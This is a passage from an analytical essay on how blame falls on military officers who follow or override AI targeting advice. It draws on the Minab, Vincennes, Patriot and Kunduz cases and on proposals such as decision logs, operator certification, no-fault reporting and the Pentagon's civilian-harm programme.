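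The officials who control the report may also have reasons to fear it. Hegseth had cut most of the staff who advise on preventing civilian harm, including nine of the ten at Central Command. None of these specialists reviewed the school before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. The Los Angeles Times notes that such a review was not mandatory and might not have caught the error. Even so, an honest report could put some of the blame on the defence secretary, whose advisers are deciding when to publish it.

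An earlier dismissal may have affected what intelligence staff expect. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, which contradicted President Donald Trump. The assessment outraged Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Cohen's sources said that leaders did not want a similar assessment of the Minab strike. An analyst who knew of Kruse's dismissal could reasonably fear reporting a mistake more than making one.

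United Nations investigators have judged the strike more severely than the Pentagon has in public. In September they said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that it was a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence itself showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Under the reasonableness test that Gary Corn described to CNN, an officer who never saw a warning would have a much better defence than a commander who saw one and went ahead. Neither the UN nor a human-rights organisation can remove an American officer from command, so their conclusions affect an officer's career only if they influence those with that power.

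### Crumple zone, diffusion or protection

In a crumple zone, someone is accused and sometimes also punished. The official account of the Vincennes case comes close to this, since it emphasised the crew's errors and praised the performance of Aegis. But the only penalty under discussion was for a lieutenant commander, and the defence secretary rejected it. The case is better described as protection by superiors, which covered both Rogers, who had made the decision, and the officers above him who had sent the ship into a crowded stretch of sea.

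In the Patriot cases, blame was spread over so many technical and institutional causes that little fell on any individual. This was probably fairer to the crews than one would expect from Elish's theory. It also meant that nobody was visibly held accountable for a classification problem the Army had known about for two decades, so the spreading of blame benefited the people responsible for the design as well as the soldiers.

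Militaries do sometimes punish people, including senior officers, as they did after the Kunduz and World Central Kitchen strikes. In both cases, the military could point to a breach of procedure and faced anger from an international aid organisation. Officers might therefore be right to expect discipline in such circumstances. As far as anyone has disclosed, neither strike involved AI advice, so these cases do not show whether a machine's involvement would make discipline more or less likely.

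It is too early to say which explanation of blame fits Minab. The long delay has so far protected everyone, from the analysts to the defence secretary. The published accounts could support reprimanding a few analysts, removing senior commanders, or finding so many small failures that nobody answers for the whole. Disciplining only the analysts would fit the crumple zone best, provided the evidence confirmed that they had little control over the database, the software or the timetable.

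Overall, these cases suggest that the nearest operator is more likely to be protected, or to share the blame with others, than to be formally punished. No officer in these cases was court-martialled for following bad machine advice. It may be more realistic for officers to expect a lost promotion, an unfavourable evaluation or years of uncertainty while superiors hold on to a report, but public documents rarely record those consequences.

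### How little a few famous cases can establish

These cases became famous because many people died, because the victims were allies or aid workers, or because journalists obtained documents the military had not meant to publish. They are not a representative sample of the times someone acted on bad machine advice. Publicity could make punishment more likely, as superiors try to satisfy the public, or less likely, since a trial or dismissal would draw more attention to decisions made higher up.

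Suppose a military confirms 200 mistaken strikes over ten years and disciplines someone in 60 of them. Ten of the strikes become famous, and only one of those leads to discipline. An officer who knew only the famous cases would put the risk of discipline at 10 per cent, when it was 30 per cent. If seven of the famous ten had led to discipline, the officer would put it at 70 per cent. Working out the true rate would require a list of confirmed errors, including those unknown outside the unit, with a record of what happened to each person involved.

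To learn whether AI changes the rate, researchers would also need to compare errors made with its advice to similar errors made without it. The cases here differ in almost every other way, including the number and nationality of the dead, the rules in force, the politics of the war and the rank of the person who decided. Even a complete list would miss the cases in which an officer rejected a bad recommendation and no harm followed, because there was nothing to investigate. An officer who wonders whether it is safe to reject the machine's advice therefore has few examples to learn from.

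## Measures meant to make blame match control

An officer can learn little from past cases about whether it is safe to refuse a machine's advice, so several writers want militaries to settle more of this before anyone uses the system. Some of their proposals would give the person who approves a strike more control. Others would shift part of the blame to people who already have control, such as designers and senior commanders. No published experiment appears to have measured how any of these proposals affects whether people in a military unit defer to the machine or override it, so the evidence for them is indirect.

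### Good people in untenable settings

Devitt starts from the political scientist Neta Crawford's complaint that militaries usually blame individuals when civilians die in disproportionate numbers. These individuals are either "bad apples" who kill deliberately or "mad apples" who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Crawford argues that militaries then treat many other deaths as accidents, even though those deaths follow predictably from rules of engagement, procedures and training.

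Devitt adds a category, "cooked apples", for people who want to protect civilians but whom the military has put in a position where they cannot make decisions properly. They may then take the blame for the result, or blame themselves. An example would be an officer who has a minute to consider a persuasive recommendation and no way to check the data behind it.

Devitt expects society to punish such people because it wants somebody to answer for the harm. Her military example is the Kunduz hospital strike. She says nobody at higher levels took responsibility afterward for the systems involved. The example is imperfect because the military disciplined a general along with the aircrew.

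Her account of how operators cope is useful even if they are rarely punished. She suggests that they may relieve the strain by trusting automatic functions too much or deliberately circumventing them to regain control. If so, a badly designed job can lead operators both to defer to the system and to override it, and threatening them with more blame would not prevent either.

### Interview questions and a safety scorecard

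Devitt proposes two tools for finding these problems before a system reaches the field. One extends the critical decision method, an interview in which a researcher takes someone back through a decision step by step. Devitt adds questions about responsibility, freedom and capability, such as:

- "How did you determine who or what system was responsible at various decision points?"
- "At what decision points did you not feel free to apply your own considerations?"
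- "At what decision points did you not feel capable?"

Suppose 20 officers work through the truck case in a simulator, and 15 say they stopped feeling free to choose once the software had sent the artillery unit a message to take aim. Designers could delay that message until the commander has seen the drone video. If they did not, a later inquiry would have evidence that most officers in the same position no longer felt free to choose.

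Devitt hopes the answers may also help predict how reviewers will assign responsibility after an incident. That seems optimistic, because the questions measure only how responsible respondents feel. Adding the question "Who did you think would be punished if this went wrong?" would measure expected blame with little extra effort.

The other tool is a scorecard for rating the risks that AI creates for workers. A regulator in New South Wales, Australia, developed it for civilian workplaces, and Devitt supplies military examples. The last column of the table, which lists who could prevent each problem, is inferred from her examples.

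| Risk | Military example | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance weakens checking | A targeting tool gives confident, reliable judgements about combatants in one particular setting | Trainers and commanders |
| People use the AI outside its purpose | A unit takes a tool for spotting passing civilians and uses it to target everyone moving in the area | The commander who redirects the tool |
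| Staff cannot review the output | Software turns intelligence into recommended orders that staff cannot verify before passing them on | Designers and buyers |
| People lose skills | A system that combines many data sources weakens staff's own reasoning about what is a lawful target | Those who set training requirements |

A completed scorecard would make it harder for these people to claim later that nobody had warned them. It would reduce the blame an operator expects only if the operator knew about it and trusted investigators to use it.

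A 2013 UK Supreme Court judgment quoted by Devitt, *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence*, gives some legal support for looking at earlier decisions. A court will more easily find fault with decisions about training and equipment when officials made them before deployment, with time to assess the risks, than with decisions made in the field. The more that earlier policy choices constrain the person in the field, the harder it is to find that person at fault. This comes close to a rule that blame should follow control. However, the case concerned the ministry's duties to its own soldiers, so it doesn't settle what a commander owes foreign civilians or how a disciplinary board should treat an officer. Devitt reports no trial of either tool.

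### Accountability at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, would move the main decision away from the operator. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he describes soldiers who see a white van after a report has linked a threat to one. Santoro disputes the common claim that only a human can read the context, arguing that engineers could put any cue systematic enough to guide a human into a model. He considers the rest to be intuition under stress and fatigue, which he thinks is a poor basis for killing. If the situation is too new for the model, he argues, a single operator under pressure is unlikely to do better.

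Santoro therefore thinks a last-moment human override is a weak safeguard. He wants the institution to decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. In the threshold model, the threshold would then come from doctrine rather than from the officer's fear of blame. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, rather than second-guess individual recommendations.

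His argument is strongest when the operator knows nothing that the system doesn't. A congressional hearing in September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, opened with a case that probably didn't meet that condition. Military Times reported that the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. This one case doesn't show how often soldiers read faces correctly, but a targeting system with no view of the man's face would have lacked the cue that led Ellison to hold fire.

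Santoro considers the objection that a human decision preserves a clear chain of responsibility. A commander who chooses to bomb a building that turns out to be a school can face consequences, but when an AI system makes the choice, it is harder to say who should. He answers that everyone in the chain is accountable, but to different degrees. Military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to those who design, buy, test and field AI. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed the protocols in good faith.

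Santoro's scheme may still free the person who fires from blame. An operator whose job is to monitor the system bears little responsibility for any single strike. The engineer, the buyer and the commander who fielded the system may each be able to show they followed procedure. The scheme could then create a responsibility gap, even though Santoro wants everyone to be accountable.

Shifting blame to designers and senior commanders would also change the imbalance between blame for wrongful strikes (F) and blame for missed targets (O). An officer who expects 9 units of blame for a wrongful strike and 1 for a missed target needs to be 90 per cent sure before approving a strike. If designers and senior commanders took two-thirds of the blame for wrongful strikes that the system recommended, F would fall to 3 and the threshold to 75 per cent, which is right if a wrongful strike does three times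 as much harm as a missed target. But if the institution also treated refusals as interference with a tested system, and O rose to 3, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent and the officer would approve too many strikes.

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) describe humans as the "last line of defense" for keeping the use of AI systems lawful. They also argue that the commander who fields a system should set criteria for when and where a unit may use it, and withdraw it when conditions change. Their example is software that identifies flooded buildings from overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. If a commander moved a targeting tool to a new region without retesting it, an inquiry would have good reason to examine that decision before the operator's.

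Official texts give less detail on how to divide responsibility. NATO's 2021 principles call for "clear human responsibility", and a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Neither sets out separate duties for developers and users.

A British training card, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, is more specific, though it is not policy. Its writers worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The card describes a hypothetical commander who launches a strike on an AI recommendation based on flawed data about civilian movements. In this scenario, the developer is responsible for the system's accuracy and for making it flag uncertainty, and the military organisation is responsible for training and guidelines. Commanders "must remain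 ultimately accountable". A British officer who read the card would learn that others share the responsibility, but not that this would reduce the officer's own.

In the United States, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover target-list software that may now fall outside it.

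### Qualified operators and certified units

Probasco and colleagues want operators to study a system in the classroom, practise with it and, if it supports lethal decisions, pass a demanding examination. The unit's commander would then formally qualify them. The unit as a whole would need frequent or continuous certification, because the conditions in which it uses the system keep changing. A designated AI safety officer would advise operators and pass on new information about faults.

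A qualification could make blame easier to predict without making officers expect less of it. An officer who did the checks the standard requires would have a defence, while one who skipped them could no longer claim not to have known about the system's weaknesses.

Certification could also expose an impossible workload. Suppose tests show that a qualified operator needs two minutes to check a target properly, which allows 30 targets an hour. If headquarters sends 90 an hour, the operator has 40 seconds for each, and much of the blame for an overlooked warning belongs to whoever set the pace. In a civil-society appeal published by Human Rights Watch (2026), signatories call for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until militaries meet conditions that include keeping the speed and scale of their systems within human cognitive capacities.

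The closest experimental evidence is about testing the machine, not the operator. The West Point cadets changed their answers more often when they believed their adviser was well tested. Training can also do harm if it consists of set drills. Hawley thinks such drills taught Patriot crews to trust their system too much. A certificate earned through set drills might make operators defer more to the machine and give them a better excuse for doing so.

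### What a decision log proves

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. A good log could show whether a particular officer had them.

In a hypothetical case, two officers each approve a recommended strike after 20 seconds, and both strikes kill civilians. The first officer's log shows 40 targets waiting, a broken video link and a refused request for more time. This evidence helps to clear him and directs attention to whoever ran the operation. The second officer's log shows a quiet shift and a working video feed that she never opened, which is strong evidence of negligence. If the logs contained only the recommendation, the officer's name and the time of approval,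 investigators could not use them to tell the two cases apart.

A log can also expose someone to blame for using independent judgement. Suppose a third officer refuses a strike on a truck that the system rates as 85 per cent likely to be correct, because he thinks he sees a child beside it. An hour later, rockets fired from the truck kill soldiers. The log lets investigators connect the truck with his refusal, which they might never have done otherwise. It contains the 85 per cent rating and his name, but perhaps no record of the child he thought he saw.

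Logs can lower the threshold substantially. In an earlier example with equal penalties, investigators discovered nine in ten wrongful strikes and one in ten missed targets, so the officer followed a recommendation to strike only when more than 90 per cent sure. If logs raised the discovery of missed targets to six in ten, the threshold would fall to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. That would be an improvement if the two errors did equal harm, because the right threshold would be 0.5. If a wrongful strike did three times as much harm as a missed target, the right threshold would be 0.75, and the logs would make the officer too willing to strike.

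The log's omissions therefore matter as much as its contents. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes that whoever authorises a strike first give a one-sentence reason. He would also hide the system's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgement. He warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. Requiring written reasons only for refusals would likewise discourage officers from overriding the system, while Talbert's rule puts the extra work on approval. An optional note for refusals would let the third officer record the child.

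A little evidence suggests that such a record could affect blame. The mock jurors in the radiology follow-up were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Talbert does not report testing his proposals, and he accepts that people under pressure may turn them into empty rituals. He also argues that no interface can protect people's judgement if their institution punishes them for exercising it, and he counts career risk among the pressures that shape their behaviour.

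Some errors would not appear in an ordinary log. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, software removes alternatives before the commander sees them, so the commander approves the only target on the screen. Investigators who had only a record of the screen might conclude that no alternative existed. They would also need to know what the software had filtered out and who had set the filter.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that reconstructing how a complex AI system produced a recommendation can be difficult. Small changes in the input can produce very different outputs. Investigators may therefore know to the second when the officer pressed the button without being able to explain why the software chose the target. Devitt makes a related complaint that Palantir's marketing presents auditability in a way that ultimately puts responsibility back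 on the user.

Routine review could make logs a fairer basis for judging officers. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the hearing that the Pentagon should check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. If reviewers sampled harmless decisions as well as disasters, they might find that an officer with one damaging override had also made nine good ones. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding AI's role to the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties, which are not specifically required to mention it. This would inform Congress, but individual officers would learn little from the reports about the personal consequences of an error.

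### Reporting errors without punishment

Officers could report more of the machine's mistakes, and their own, if doing so did not endanger their careers. American civil aviation offers a model. Pilots can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. A pilot who promptly reports an inadvertent violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

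A military version with the same limits would probably exclude a strike that killed civilians. It would cover near misses, such as when an officer catches in time a false recommendation or an outdated record like the one behind the Minab strike. Probasco and colleagues come close to this. They suggest that AI safety officers document incidents as other safety officers document mishaps, and that the military publish some of the reports, but they do not propose protecting the people who file them.

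If protection reduced the penalties for following bad advice and for overriding good advice in the same proportion, the threshold would not change. The benefit would be better estimates of p, because a unit that heard about ten near misses in fog would know to distrust the system in fog. Protecting only one kind of error would change behaviour more directly. For example, an officer who could safely report a missed target but not a wrongful strike would have even more reason to hold fire. The aviation scheme cannot show which effect would be larger in a targeting cell, where the person reading the report may also write the officer's evaluation.

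### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

All these measures need people to investigate errors and act on what they find. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm was supposed to provide many of those people. The department was to finish the plan's 11 objectives and 133 actions by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May that it had not fully achieved any of the objectives.

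By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of its eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had hired specialists, issued policies and set up a centre for civilian protection. Then officials proposed cutting or abolishing parts of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the work stalled anyway. The Army stopped funding a data platform for recording incidents in a standard way, which it had expected to introduce in October 2025. It also stopped funding instructors for "red teams", which independently challenge plans and can help catch mistaken targets.

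The plan's steering committee also did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. Even then, some entries named only broad groups such as "combatant commands". Spreading accountability for AI along a chain of designers, buyers and commanders could create a similar problem, because people in a large organisation may neglect a duty they all share.

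The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy did not agree to write a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff disputed several findings and said the department was still meeting its legal duties. Critics thought the inspector general was too mild. An analysis on Just Security said the Pentagon was violating the law, and a former head of harm assessments at the civilian-protection centre told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash".

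The inspector general was evaluating the civilian-harm plan, not AI systems, but the cuts also affect officers who approve a machine's recommendations. With fewer specialists and red teams, they have less help catching bad targets but the same formal responsibility for them. Without a standard record of incidents, fewer wrongful strikes may come to light, which would lower the expected blame for approving one. But if a strike does reach the news, the officer who approved it may have more trouble proving that the checks were as good as possible.
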